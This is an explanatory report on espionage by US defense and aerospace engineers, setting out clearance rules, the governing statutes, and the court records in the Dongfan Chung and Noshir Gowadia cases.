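# Espionage by engineers at US defense and aerospace contractors

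## Defense contractors, security clearances and the laws on secrets

Since the 1970s a small number of engineers at US defense and aerospace companies have passed technical secrets to foreign states. For example, a federal judge convicted Dongfan Chung, who had a long career on the space shuttle at Rockwell and Boeing, of economic espionage for China. A jury convicted Noshir Gowadia of giving China stealth technology he had learned at Northrop while working on the B-2 bomber. Both were insiders, meaning people with current or past authorized access to an organization's secrets. The charges prosecutors could bring depended on rules about who may hold which documents. Those rules exist because the US government entrusts many of its military secrets to private companies.

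### Why private companies hold military secrets

The US armed forces buy their aircraft, missiles and satellites from companies, so company engineers create some of the military's secrets. Noshir Gowadia, for example, helped create the secret he later gave away. *United States v. Noshir Gowadia* (McKeown, 2014), the appeals court opinion that upheld his convictions, describes him as a lead engineer of the system that hides the B-2's heat from infrared sensors.

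A cleared contractor is a private company that the US government has approved to do classified work. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the process. The agency that wants the work done writes security requirements into the contract and tells the company which information is classified. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, decides whether the company may have access and, if so, grants it a "facility clearance". The company must then run its own security program under a common federal manual, including an insider threat program to detect and respond to harmful acts by its own people.

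DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. In fiscal year 2025, it had 479 people doing this work and carried out a little over 4,600 security reviews. At that rate, the average facility would wait more than two and a half years for a review, while Defense Department guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months. The gap may matter less than these figures suggest, because some of the facilities hold no classified material. Companies are responsible for day-to-day protection.

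### Clearances and need-to-know

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may be given classified information up to a certain level. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a notice from the office that oversees classification, names Executive Order 13526 as the source of the current rules. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. The earlier *Executive Order 12958* used the same scale and required the classifying official to be able to identify or describe the damage.

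Engineers can apply for a security clearance only if an employer with classified work sponsors them. They then fill in a long questionnaire on subjects such as foreign relatives, travel, debts and criminal record. An investigation follows, and then an adjudication, in which an official weighs the findings and decides (GAO, *Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). DCSA performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs vetting reform, DCSA's investigations recently took about 60 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the tier that includes Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Once someone has a clearance, automated checks of their records continue under a system known as continuous vetting. DCSA no longer requires contractor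 staff to be reinvestigated at fixed intervals (DCSA, 2026).

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals gives contractor staff a legal process before the government can deny or revoke a clearance. Its director, Perry Russell-Hunter, told a government-industry advisory committee in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the minutes in NISPPAC (2026). This does not necessarily mean the check is lax, since employers have little reason to put forward people they expect to fail.

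A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but an engineer must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the job requires the specific information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who designs satellite antennas is not entitled to the B-2's infrared data. This rule limits how much any one insider can reach, but it does not prevent the misuse of material the job does require, which for a lead engineer can cover most of a system.

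### The size of the cleared workforce

The latest official figure for contractors, from September 2026, is about 948,000 industry employees enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, according to a DCSA official cited in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). That implies a total enrollment of about 3.8 million, which is consistent with the "roughly four million" clearance holders that DCSA's director gave in January 2025 in *Officials say federal employee background check system overhaul is finally on the* (Government Executive, 2025).

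The latest full breakdown of security clearances is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, and 2,949,756 of them had it. The contractor entries add up to 1,030,280 eligible and 944,974 with access, which is about a quarter of everyone eligible and nearly a third of everyone with access. Half of the contractors with access had it at the Top Secret level, compared with a little over a third of the government employees and military personnel with access.

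ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, published larger numbers, putting the eligible population at about 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. Its source was a Defense Department chart that omits four intelligence agencies and, as the Performance Accountability Council notes, still counts people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. None of these totals is reliable to the last digit. When GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, it found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete.

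### Three kinds of protected information

Clearances control access to classified information, which the government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Data on how the B-2 suppresses its infrared signature is an aerospace example. In October 2002, Gowadia wrote to a Swiss defense official who was not authorized to receive this information, describing his success with that work and offering to do the same kind of work on Swiss helicopters.

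Export-controlled data is technical information, often unclassified, that may not go to foreigners without a license. Whether data is controlled depends on its subject and recipient, and the document need not be marked. The rules cover, for example, the design of an exhaust nozzle that makes a cruise missile harder for a heat-seeking weapon to find. Gowadia designed such a nozzle for China, and the jury convicted him of exporting defense services and technical data there without a license. Inside the United States, citizens and permanent residents can generally work with such data without a clearance.

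A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. It belongs to the company, which decides who may see it. *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), the appeals court opinion in Chung's case, discusses documents about an antenna that Boeing proposed for the space shuttle. Two of them listed the tasks and working hours needed to install it. A rival bidder could use that information even though it is not a military secret.

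One document can fall under more than one of these headings, and many engineering documents do not clearly fall under any. Federal agents found some 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents at Chung's home. The government charged six documents as trade secrets, four on the antenna and two on the Delta IV rocket. It did not allege that the roughly 700 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database were trade secrets. None of the counts on which the judge convicted him required proof that anything was classified. Prosecutors choose a few documents for which they can prove their case, so the small number charged does not show that the other pages were worthless. The government also prosecuted Chi Mak, a naval contractor's engineer who knew Chung, under the export rules over technical data.

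A security clearance governs access only to classified information, but much of what these engineers took was export-controlled or commercially secret. An employee can handle that material every day without the government ever having checked them. Even when the government has checked an employee, its need-to-know rule does not cover the company's own files, so the employer sets any limits on access to them.

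### The four laws

Prosecutors have relied mainly on four statutes, and each requires them to prove something different.

The Espionage Act of 1917 protects "information relating to the national defense". That phrase is older than the modern classification system, but in practice prosecutors bring cases over classified material. Under section 793, they must prove that a person willfully gave such information to someone not entitled to it, or willfully kept it without authorization. If the person held the information in memory and not on paper, they must also prove that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 794 covers the more serious offense of delivering such information, or trying to deliver it, to a foreign government or its agent, with intent or reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a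 foreign nation.

The Arms Export Control Act makes it a crime to willfully export military goods, technical data or "defense services" without a required license. Help with a design can count as a defense service even if the engineer ships no hardware. In Gowadia's trial, the government also had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that what he exported was not in the public domain. An engineer who sends a foreign customer only material from published textbooks has therefore not exported technical data. The definition of technical data also excluded basic marketing information.

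Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers trade secrets taken for a foreign state's benefit. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied, passed on or possessed a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or an instrumentality or agent of one. For possession, the defendant must also have known that someone had obtained the secret without authorization. Graber explains that intent is enough to establish the foreign element, so the prosecutor does not have to show that a foreign official asked for the papers or that they ever left the defendant's house.

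Section 951, the foreign-agent statute, applies to anyone other than a diplomat who acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The prosecutor must prove that the person agreed to operate under that government's direction or control, but the information involved need not be secret. Private enthusiasm for a foreign country is not enough, so the charge is hard to prove when the handler (the official or agent who directs a spy) is abroad and the instructions are decades old.

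Old conduct is hard to prosecute under the other charges too. Every offense charged against Chung had a five-year statute of limitations, so the government had to prove crimes committed after February 6, 2003. It could use his letters from the 1980s only as evidence of what he was still doing after that date.

### What counts as a trade secret

Chung's appeal was the first occasion on which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to interpret the Economic Espionage Act's definition of a trade secret. Graber held that the government must prove three elements:

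1. The information is actually secret, because the public neither knows it nor can readily ascertain it.
2. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The secrecy gives the information independent economic value.

Boeing engineers had presented material similar to that in the antenna papers at a NASA-sponsored conference that competitors attended. But they had not disclosed how many elements (the small radiating units that make up this type of antenna) the design would use, and the court treated that number as secret.

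Boeing had not locked up any of the four papers and had marked only two of them as proprietary, but the court still found its measures reasonable. Guards checked identification at the door, the company reserved the right to search bags and cars, and staff received training and signed confidentiality agreements. Graber cites a 1996 decision, *Buffets, Inc. v. Klinke*, in which an employer failed this part of the test. The same court denied protection to job manuals because employees could take them home and nobody had told them that the manuals were secret.

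Economic value was the part of the trade secret definition most open to dispute, because NASA never put the antenna on the shuttle and Boeing had no competitor at the time to install it. Emad Farag, a Boeing engineer, testified that a rival could use the lists of hours to see how Boeing worked and what each kind of task cost it, and so underbid Boeing on later contracts. The number of elements in the antenna mattered because it revealed that Boeing could do without an active cooling system, and other companies were free to compete to build the antenna itself. The court accepted this. By that reasoning, a document from an abandoned project can still be a trade secret if a competitor could learn something from it about the next project.

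Federal appeals courts disagree about whether "the public" in the first element means people in general or the people who could profit from the information. Graber did not need to settle the question, because Chung did not argue that outsiders could readily have found the information. The difference could be large in aerospace, where a fact that every specialist in stress analysis knows may be unknown to everyone else.

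## Dongfan Chung at Rockwell and Boeing

Dongfan "Greg" Chung worked on American aircraft and spacecraft for most of the period from 1964 to 2006, and for some of that time he also supplied technical material to China's aviation industry. Two court opinions contain most of the public evidence. Judge Cormac Carney, who tried Chung without a jury, set out his findings in *U.S. v. Chung* (2009), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Two years later, Judge Graber, writing for a three-judge appeals panel, reviewed the evidence again letter by letter. The panel upheld every conviction but rejected part of Carney's findings about whom Chung conspired with and when.

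### From helicopters to the space shuttle

Chung came from Liaoning Province in northeastern China and was ten when his family fled to Taiwan during the civil war, according to The Wire China. He moved to the United States in the early 1960s and became a citizen in 1972.

Boeing hired Chung in 1964 as a stress analyst, an engineer who calculates whether a structure can bear the loads on it. He started on the airframe and rotor hub of the CH-47 Chinook, a military transport helicopter. In 1969 he moved to McDonnell Douglas, where he worked on the wings of the DC-10 airliner and the F-15 fighter. He was back at Boeing in 1972, in Wichita, Kansas, on a program to keep the B-52 bomber in service longer. In the fall of 1973 he joined Rockwell in Downey, California, where he worked for the next 26 years. Boeing bought Rockwell's space division in 1996, and he moved to its Huntington Beach plant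 in 1999. For most of this time he worked on the forward fuselage of the space shuttle.

Chung held a Secret clearance from 1973 until 2002, including the whole period in which Chinese officials are known to have asked him for information.

### Letters and manuals, 1979 to 1985

The earliest item Graber describes is a 1979 letter from Chung to a Professor Gu at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Chung had sent Gu graduate course materials, a book and magazine articles. He added that he wished to contribute to "China's Four Modernizations", the Chinese government's program for agriculture, industry, defense, and science and technology. Gu thanked him, and the record contains no later contact between them.

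This exchange is weak evidence of spying. The professor later became a US citizen. He did not remember Chung when an FBI agent telephoned him before the trial, and prosecutors did not tell the defense about that call. After the trial, the professor told Chung's lawyer that the materials could have come from textbooks and other publications. He also said that Chinese intellectuals around the world used such language about China's modernization without meaning that they supported its government. The appeals judges held that this information would not have changed the verdict, because the government had considerable other evidence that Chung wanted to help China.

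The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009) dates the first "tasking" letters from people in the Chinese aviation industry to 1979. In Graber's account, however, the only correspondence from around that year is with the university professor, and the first requests for information come in 1985.

By then Chung was exchanging letters with Chen Qinan, a project manager at a state company that imported and exported aircraft technology, about what to bring to a "technical exchange" in China. Chen wanted material on the structural design of aircraft and armed helicopters and on their fatigue life (how long a structure can take repeated loads before it fails). Chung said he had only part of the helicopter data because the Defense Department controlled it. He also offered to cover the space shuttle, although Chen had not asked for shuttle material. He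 told Chen that information about the shuttle was "classified as secret". Whatever the true status of the papers, Chung believed, or wanted Chen to believe, that he was offering something restricted.

On July 14, 1985, while visiting the Nanchang Aircraft Company, a factory under China's aviation ministry, Chung received a tasking list of information the Chinese side wanted. It covered methods for calculating the fatigue life of aircraft and helicopters, including US military specifications. Chung later wrote to Feng, the factory's chief engineer, enclosing answers to questions he had been unable to answer in Nanchang. He said Zhao Zhen Lan, the education consul at China's San Francisco consulate, would arrange delivery of some books.

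In another letter, Chung mentioned 27 manuals he had sent and attached a catalog of 24 structural manuals from the Rockwell division that made the B-1 bomber. According to the Department of Justice, Rockwell had barred sharing the B-1 manuals with anyone outside the company except "selected federal agencies". Graber concludes that Chung sent the B-1 material through the consul in 1985, in response to a one-time request, and finds no contact with Chen, Feng or the consul after that year.

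Chung's delivery of the B-1 manuals is the best-documented transfer of restricted company material in the case, because he described it in his own letters. The evidence that he fulfilled the rest of the 1985 requests is less direct. Kevin Moberly, the lead agent, testified that documents matching both Chen's requests and the Nanchang list were in Chung's home when agents searched it 21 years later. Some were briefings on laminate slides, which are easier to explain as lecture material than as office files. But a stress analyst would own papers on fatigue anyway, so the match is stronger evidence that Chung could have fulfilled the requests than that he did.

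### Gu Weihao

Prosecutors called Gu Weihao, a senior official in China's aviation ministry, Chung's handler. Neither side tried to prove that Gu was connected to the Harbin professor. Gu visited Chung in Los Angeles and wrote to him on March 25, 1986, after returning to Beijing. Gu was then researching damage tolerance, the ability of a structure to stay safe with cracks in it, and hoped Chung would advise him often.

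Gu's letter of May 2, 1987, is the most incriminating in the case. He asked for help with "difficult technical issues" in the design of a 150-seat airliner and the space shuttle, and particularly for information on quality control. He proposed a small meeting in Guangzhou, "which is very safe", and offered to pay for the trip. He suggested that Chung could say he was visiting relatives or Hong Kong, or that an art institution in Guangzhou could invite Chung's wife, an artist, and Chung could travel as her companion. Gu recommended sending information through Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor, as this was "much safer than others". He closed by congratulating the couple on being able to realize their "wish of dedicating yourselves to the service of your country".

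Agents found this letter in Mak's house, and Graber does not discuss whether Mak had passed it on. The panel still treated this letter and a later one, taken together, as proof of an agreement among the three men.

Gu wrote the later letter on April 12, 1988. China was about to create a ministry covering both aircraft and spacecraft, and he asked Chung to provide information on "advanced technologies" without keeping to the limits they had discussed in the United States. He wrote that sending it through Mak would be "faster and safer." The Department of Justice places that phrase in the 1987 letter, but Graber quotes it from the 1988 letter.

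No later requests from Gu are documented. In December 1988 Gu wrote that he had received no reply to his letters from the start of the year. Chung eventually answered and apologized for the delay, but did not mention the requests. In July 1992 Gu reported that he had fully retired. Chung hosted him in the United States in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but wrote in his journal only about airport pickups, restaurants and sightseeing. He noted further letters to Gu in 1996, 1997, 2001 and 2003, but their contents are unknown.

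Chung was not candid about these friendships. In an interview on April 24, 2006, he told federal agents that he had met Mak in 1992 through Gu, whom he described as an exchange scholar, but his journals list four social visits with Mak in 1990.

### The shuttle specifications, 2001 to 2003

Chung traveled to China in April 2001 and gave presentations on the space shuttle to Chinese engineers. That year he also signed an access agreement for the Shuttle Drawing System, a Boeing database of specifications for the work processes used on every part of the shuttle. Engineers could use it only if they had a password and a need to know. By signing, Chung confirmed that he understood that its contents were export-controlled.

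Chung left Boeing in September 2002. Graber and the Department of Justice wrote that he retired. Carney wrote that Boeing laid him off after he declined to move to Houston, where the company was relocating parts of the shuttle program. Chung was 66 and might well have described himself as retired after the layoff.

Chung went to China that same month for the National Day celebrations. Just before the trip he downloaded more than 500 specifications from the shuttle database. On more than a third of the documents he took from the database, he painted correction fluid over details such as the user's name or the time of the download, and on one he covered a warning that the contents were proprietary. On another he wrote Chi Mak's name in Chinese, with Mak's home and work telephone numbers. In his journal for the trip he mentioned only tourism. In January 2003, back in California, he started an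 index of the specifications on his home computer.

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, and Boeing brought Chung back as a contractor to help evaluate the accident. The sequence of events that year matters because the limitations period began on February 6:

- On February 10 Chung wrote to Gu Weihao.
- In early 2003 he noted in his journal, on 21 separate occasions, that he had been entering or organizing "spec material".
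- On March 27 he wrote that he was done, and the next day he created a second, reorganized index.
- Between September and November he downloaded more specifications at Boeing.
- On December 15 he made his last changes to both index files.
- On December 27 he flew to China.

There is no direct evidence of what he did on that trip or whether he gave anyone the specifications. The government had no witness to a handover and no letter acknowledging one. But the timing is suggestive, since he finished the index twelve days before leaving, and he probably did not spend months numbering process specifications out of personal interest alone.

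According to Carney, Chung's clearance ended in 2002, so he apparently had none when he made the downloads in late 2003. The specifications were export-controlled but not classified, and Boeing could give a contractor access to them on its own authority.

### The trash and the house

Federal agents discovered Chung while investigating Chi Mak. They searched Mak's home in October 2005 and found Chung's details in several address books. In a second search in June 2006, they found Gu's 1987 letter.

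The agents also found a tasking list at Mak's home, in an envelope addressed to Mak with his sister's name in the return address. It asked for Boeing's technical information on chemical milling (shaping metal by dissolving it), a NASA program for structural analysis, and McDonnell Douglas's manufacturing standards for the F-15 and F-18 fighters. Mak had no access to aviation technology, so the FBI suspected that the list was meant for Chung. It was the most specific request for military aircraft data in the case, and the only one linked to Chung solely by inference. Chung's lawyers objected that the list did not name him and that agents had not found it in his home. Graber accepted that this might reduce its value as evidence, but held that Carney could consider it because Chung had access to such information and agents found matching documents in his home.

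Agents then began watching Chung's house and going through his trash. Between August 4 and September 1, 2006, they recovered more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents that he had hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. The documents included design drawings, material specifications and engineering modification reports for the shuttle and the International Space Station. Chung had written in his journal that he "got rid of old newspaper" 27 times from November 2004 to August 2006. Nobody has established whether the newspapers he threw out earlier also contained documents.

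On September 11, 2006, agents interviewed Chung and, with his consent, searched his house. They found more than 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents, about 250,000 of them in binders in an unfinished storage area beneath the house. More than 700 documents came from the shuttle database. Some of these were inside newspapers under the stairs, and others were in the fireplace and the garbage. Chung had also kept his letters, tasking lists and journals, which supplied most of the evidence about the 1980s.

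Both courts put the total in the house at more than 300,000 pages. The Department of Justice reported "more than 250,000 pages" in the house and crawl space together, which is true but understates the total and is close to the courts' figure for the storage area alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer convicted of espionage* gives "some 300,000 documents", but the figure refers to pages, and a single report can run to hundreds of pages.

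Much of the collection concerned programs Chung had worked on, including the Chinook, the F-15 and the B-52 before he joined Rockwell in 1973. But it also included two documents on the fueling system of the Delta IV rocket, a program he never worked on, according to the indictment as reported in *Former Boeing Engineer Allegedly Shared Shuttle, Rocket Secrets With China*. Prosecutor Ivy Wang told the court that Boeing had spent $50 million and used 30 engineers over five years to develop the technology, and that staff had orders to lock away paper copies every evening (*First U.S. Economic Espionage Trial Wraps Up*). Graber does not explain how Chung got the documents.

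### A book, a pack rat and a supervisor's permission

Chung told the agents that he wanted the documents for a book he was planning about the space shuttle. He said he had put NASA documents inside newspapers when he threw them out so that they would not blow around the trash area. He also claimed that his supervisor, William Novak, had exempted him from Boeing's general rule against taking work documents home. Chung said Novak had asked whether he wanted papers that Boeing would otherwise destroy when it closed the division's offices.

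Chung's lawyers did not deny that he felt an affinity for China or that he had lectured there decades earlier. They argued that the lectures used public information and that he had never agreed to hand over anything sensitive. His attorney Thomas Bienert said he had walked a risky line but "never went to the next level". HeraldNet reported that the defense called him a "pack rat" who might have broken Boeing's policy but not the law. The defense also said the government could not prove he had given China any of the papers.

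The appeals judges found that a reasonable judge could reject the book explanation, because the only evidence for it was Chung's own word and he had a history of sending technical documents to China. The correction fluid also weakens that explanation, since an author has no obvious reason to hide who downloaded a specification and when.

Novak's testimony did not decisively support Chung's conviction for lying about him. Novak testified that when the shuttle group moved to a smaller building in 1999, he told his engineers to put obsolete data in designated dumpsters and to box up the rest for secure storage. He did not recall telling anyone to take papers home, or Chung asking to. Graber conceded that this did not directly contradict Chung. The panel upheld the conviction by inference from how carefully Boeing had handled disposal and from the testimony of several engineers that they could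 borrow papers for a short time but never keep them. Even if Novak had given permission in 1999, it could not have covered the specifications that Chung downloaded in 2002 and 2003.

The explanation that Chung was a pack rat is more plausible for the oldest papers. He still had files on a bomber he last worked on in 1973, so he did not need a foreign request to hoard documents. But hoarding is a poor explanation for the indexing and for Mak's telephone numbers on a shuttle specification.

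### "Over thirty years"

A grand jury indicted Chung on February 6, 2008. The charges covered trade secrets on the shuttle, the Delta IV and the C-17 military transport plane, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Charged with Economic Espionage* (2008). The government later dropped five counts, and none of the six remaining documents concerned the C-17. After a ten-day trial in June 2009 and about three weeks of deliberation, Carney convicted Chung on July 16 of six counts of economic espionage, as well as conspiracy, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making a false statement. He acquitted Chung of obstructing justice.

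Carney wrote that Chung had been an agent of China "for over thirty years" and had taken Boeing's information under Chinese "direction and control". He wrote that Chung had sent the information by mail and sea freight, and through Chi Mak and the Chinese consulate.

The evidence Graber describes does not support a period of thirty years. Thirty years before the search of the house was September 1976, but the first letter dates from 1979. Even if the thirty years are counted back from the verdict, they depend on the exchange with the Harbin professor, and the panel found no evidence that Chung had agreed to send him anything unavailable to the public. The documented requests date from 1985 to 1988. They were followed by more than a decade of mostly social contact, the 2001 lectures, and the downloads.

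The appeals judges had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution and decide whether any rational judge or jury could have found Chung guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, even if they would not have convicted him themselves. By upholding the verdict, they found Carney's inferences permissible, which is a lower standard than finding them correct.

That standard mattered most on the foreign-agent count. The government had to show that a Chinese official was directing or controlling Chung after February 6, 2003, but it had no instruction to him from that period. According to Graber, direct evidence proved the downloading and indexing, the trip, the letter to Gu, the library and the papers in the trash. The evidence linking these to China was circumstantial. The panel reasoned that Chung could still have been acting on directions from the 1980s, that Gu's 1987 letter could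 be read as passing him on to Mak as his new handler, and that he might have done such tedious indexing "because someone in China wanted him to".

The economic espionage counts were easier to uphold because intent to benefit China was enough. The panel inferred that intent from Chung's earlier conduct, since no evidence showed that he planned to send those particular papers. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) describes a ruling in another case that overturned economic espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved this element.

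Carney had found that Chung was conspiring, within the five-year period, with Gu Weihao, Chi Mak and seven other people, among them the Harbin professor, Chen, Feng and several consular officials. The panel accepted only Mak as a co-conspirator. It found no contact between Chung and the seven during the period, and some of them had only had dinner with him. Gu had last asked for information in 1988, and one letter of unknown content in 2003 could not prove that the arrangement was still in effect.

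Chung's conviction for conspiring with Mak stood, but the evidence is thin. It consists of Gu's advice in the 1980s to use Mak as a channel, Mak's name and numbers on one specification, and the inference that Chung was collecting documents for the same purpose as before. Prosecutors said the two men met regularly after Chung lost his job, according to the Los Angeles Times. Graber mentions one social visit in 2002 and does not identify any document that Mak carried for Chung.

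### Sentence and appeal

On February 8, 2010, Carney sentenced Chung, then 73, to 188 months in prison, a little under 16 years. He said he could not "put a price tag" on national security and that he wanted to tell China to "stop sending your spies here", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010).

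Much of the argument over Chung's sentence was about which federal guideline to use. The guidelines give each crime an offense level, and higher levels mean longer terms. No guideline covers acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so Judge Carney had to pick the closest match. Chung's lawyers proposed the one for theft, which starts at level 6 and rises with the financial loss. Carney chose the one for gathering national defense information, which starts at level 30, reasoning that nobody could measure the financial loss from being a foreign agent. The appeals judges agreed.

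In defending that choice, Graber wrote that Chung "gathered and gave to Chinese officials" nonpublic information on the X-37 space vehicle, the Delta IV, the F-15 and the Chinook. Chung's lawyer, John Cline, challenged this in a petition for rehearing in October 2011. He wrote that none of the material was classified and that the record contained no evidence that Chung had "transmitted" any secret material to China (the Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*). The objection is strong for at least the X-37 and the Delta IV. In reviewing the evidence, Graber wrote that agents found documents on both at Chung's home, but did not describe him delivering any. The court denied the petition on December 16, 2011.

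Chung died on May 28, 2020, aged 84, ten days after testing positive for COVID-19 at a federal prison in North Carolina (Federal Bureau of Prisons, *Inmate Death at FCI Butner (Low)*, 2020).

Chung was the first person convicted at trial of stealing or holding trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported when the trial opened that six similar cases had settled and that this was the first economic espionage case to reach trial. Some accounts overstate this. The Wire China describes Chung as the first person ever convicted of economic espionage, but others had already pleaded guilty to it. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction by trial under the Economic Espionage Act, but prosecutors had already won trials under the act's separate section on commercial theft of trade secrets.

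### Motive

In his letters, Chung seems attached to China and proud of his profession. He called China his "motherland", wanted to help modernize it, and asked to visit its aircraft factories so that he could "contribute" his expertise. Gu Weihao appealed to the same feelings when he wrote of service to "your country", 15 years after Chung had become an American citizen.

Graber mentions little about money, only Gu's small present and his offer to pay for a trip. An FBI official said at the time of the sentencing that Chung had acted out of allegiance to his native country, while the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer gets 15 years in spying for China* reported that it was still unclear whether he had acted out of loyalty or for financial gain. The letters suggest loyalty, but Chung never confirmed it. He denied being a spy, and at his sentencing he said he loved the United States.

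Chung's reasons may also have changed over the years. He and Gu discuss only personal matters in their surviving letters from after 1988, so there is no statement from Chung about why he began to download and index the shuttle specifications in his late sixties.

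## Noshir Gowadia and the B-2 bomber

Prosecutors had more direct evidence against Noshir Gowadia than against Dongfan Chung. They had the emails in which Gowadia sent design files to China and arranged his pay, and about seventy pages of notes describing what he had done. His lawyer told the jury that he had given China a design for a cruise missile's exhaust nozzle. Much of the argument at his trial was about whether the information was secret.

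Chung was still collecting documents while he worked for Boeing, but all the sales that prosecutors proved against Gowadia took place more than a decade after he left Northrop and several years after he lost his clearance.

### Heat, nozzles and lock-on range

Everything warm gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A metal surface at 900 kelvin (about 630°C) emits 81 times as much per square meter as the same surface at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day. A jet engine's two strong sources of this radiation are the hot metal of the turbine and tailpipe, visible mainly from behind, and the exhaust plume, which a sensor can also detect from the side.

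A heat-seeking missile, such as the American AIM-9 that fighters fire at other aircraft, uses an infrared sensor in its nose to steer toward a heat source. Its lock-on range is the distance at which the sensor can distinguish the target well enough to track it. The radiation reaching the sensor falls with the square of the distance, so if one ignores absorption by the air, an engineer must remove three quarters of an aircraft's infrared output to halve the lock-on range. An enemy who knew the B-2's lock-on range would know how close a fighter has to get before it can fire.

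The nozzle is the opening through which exhaust leaves the engine. A round nozzle produces a compact jet that stays hot in the middle, because the gas mixes with cold air only around its edge. A wide, flat nozzle gives the jet more edge, so the exhaust mixes with the air and cools sooner. A round opening of one square meter has a perimeter of about 3.5 meters, while a slot of the same area, four meters wide and 25 centimeters high, has a perimeter of 8.5 meters. Designers can also bend the duct to hide the turbine, or put a surface beneath the exhaust to block the view from the ground.

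The B-2's engines sit deep inside the aircraft, and their exhaust flows across the wing through flat nozzles, according to *The B-2 Engineer Who Became a Spy*, an article in the Indian American online magazine American Kahani. Flattening and bending a duct usually reduces thrust and adds weight, so a designer has to know how much of each penalty to accept. Gowadia's experience with these tradeoffs was useful to anyone who wanted to hide an engine's heat.

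### Northrop, Los Alamos and the papers he kept

Gowadia grew up in Bombay, moved to the United States in 1963 to study aeronautical engineering and became a citizen in 1969. He worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*. For seven of those years he worked on the B-2's tailpipe under the code name "Blueberry Milkshake". He later claimed that "the entire geometry came from me" and called himself the father of the bomber. The appeals court described him more modestly, as a lead engineer of the infrared system.

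The date he lost access to the B-2's secrets is less clear. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015), a witness testified that Gowadia signed a debriefing document on June 30, 1984, when he left Northrop. He may instead have left one secret program then, two years before he left the company, but Chief Judge Susan Oki Mollway did not discuss the discrepancy in her order.

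American Kahani attributes Gowadia's departure to a rare blood disorder. Doctors had warned him that he could die if he did not work less. He moved to Albuquerque, New Mexico, and became a consultant with a security clearance. His projects included nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a security assessment of the F-22 fighter and upgrades to Air Force One. The U.S. Department of Justice says his clearance ended in 1997 but gives no reason. He may not have lost it for misconduct, since contractors can lose their clearances when they no longer have classified work.

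When agents searched Gowadia's house in 2005, they found classified documents from his years at Northrop and from the early 1990s, when he was a contract engineer at Los Alamos. The FBI's lead agent, Thatcher Mohajerin, wrote that he had also seen graphs apparently traced from classified originals (Boylan, 2005, *Secrets sold*, Honolulu Advertiser). According to McKeown, Gowadia had cut the word "secret" out of one document and had cut up others to conceal their source.

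There is no public evidence that Gowadia sold anything while he worked at Northrop, so closer monitoring of his foreign contacts there might have turned up nothing. An inventory of his documents might have revealed that some were missing, but it could not have stopped him from using what he remembered. At his sentencing, he told the judge that he could calculate lock-on ranges in his head.

### A course abroad and three sales pitches

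Gowadia's company, N.S. Gowadia, Inc., sold consulting services and the Advanced Infrared Suppression System, a product meant to reduce the heat signature of aircraft. McKeown writes that Gowadia started the company shortly after leaving Northrop. *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*, Kidwell's Air Force account, gives the starting year as 1999. Gowadia was a consultant throughout, so the difference may only reflect the date of incorporation.

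On December 12 and 13, 1999, Gowadia taught a course on stealth technology in a country that the FBI did not name, using material stored on a laptop. Air Force officers reviewed the material years later and judged the course classified, and Gowadia admitted in an interview that he had disclosed classified information there. The first criminal complaint, in which the FBI accused him of giving secrets to eight countries, included the course. But none of the 17 counts that went to the jury concerned it, and the guilty verdicts cover only four countries.

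The three sales pitches are better documented. On October 23, 2002, Gowadia faxed the Swiss official a proposal to reduce the heat signature of a military helicopter, the TH-98 Eurocopter, and included Top Secret information about an American system. He also emailed business people in Israel and Germany about protecting commercial aircraft and included information classified Secret and Top Secret. The classified information in these messages was the B-2's lock-on range.

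None of the three hired him, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Maui man guilty in leak of B-2 secrets* (2010). He had given the information away. In a written statement to the FBI, he said he disclosed classified material "to establish the technological credibility with potential customers for future business".

### Six trips to China

China hired Gowadia, and between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips there at the Chinese government's expense to help design and test an exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. He often entered and left without a visa or a stamp in his passport, and he used email accounts under false names.

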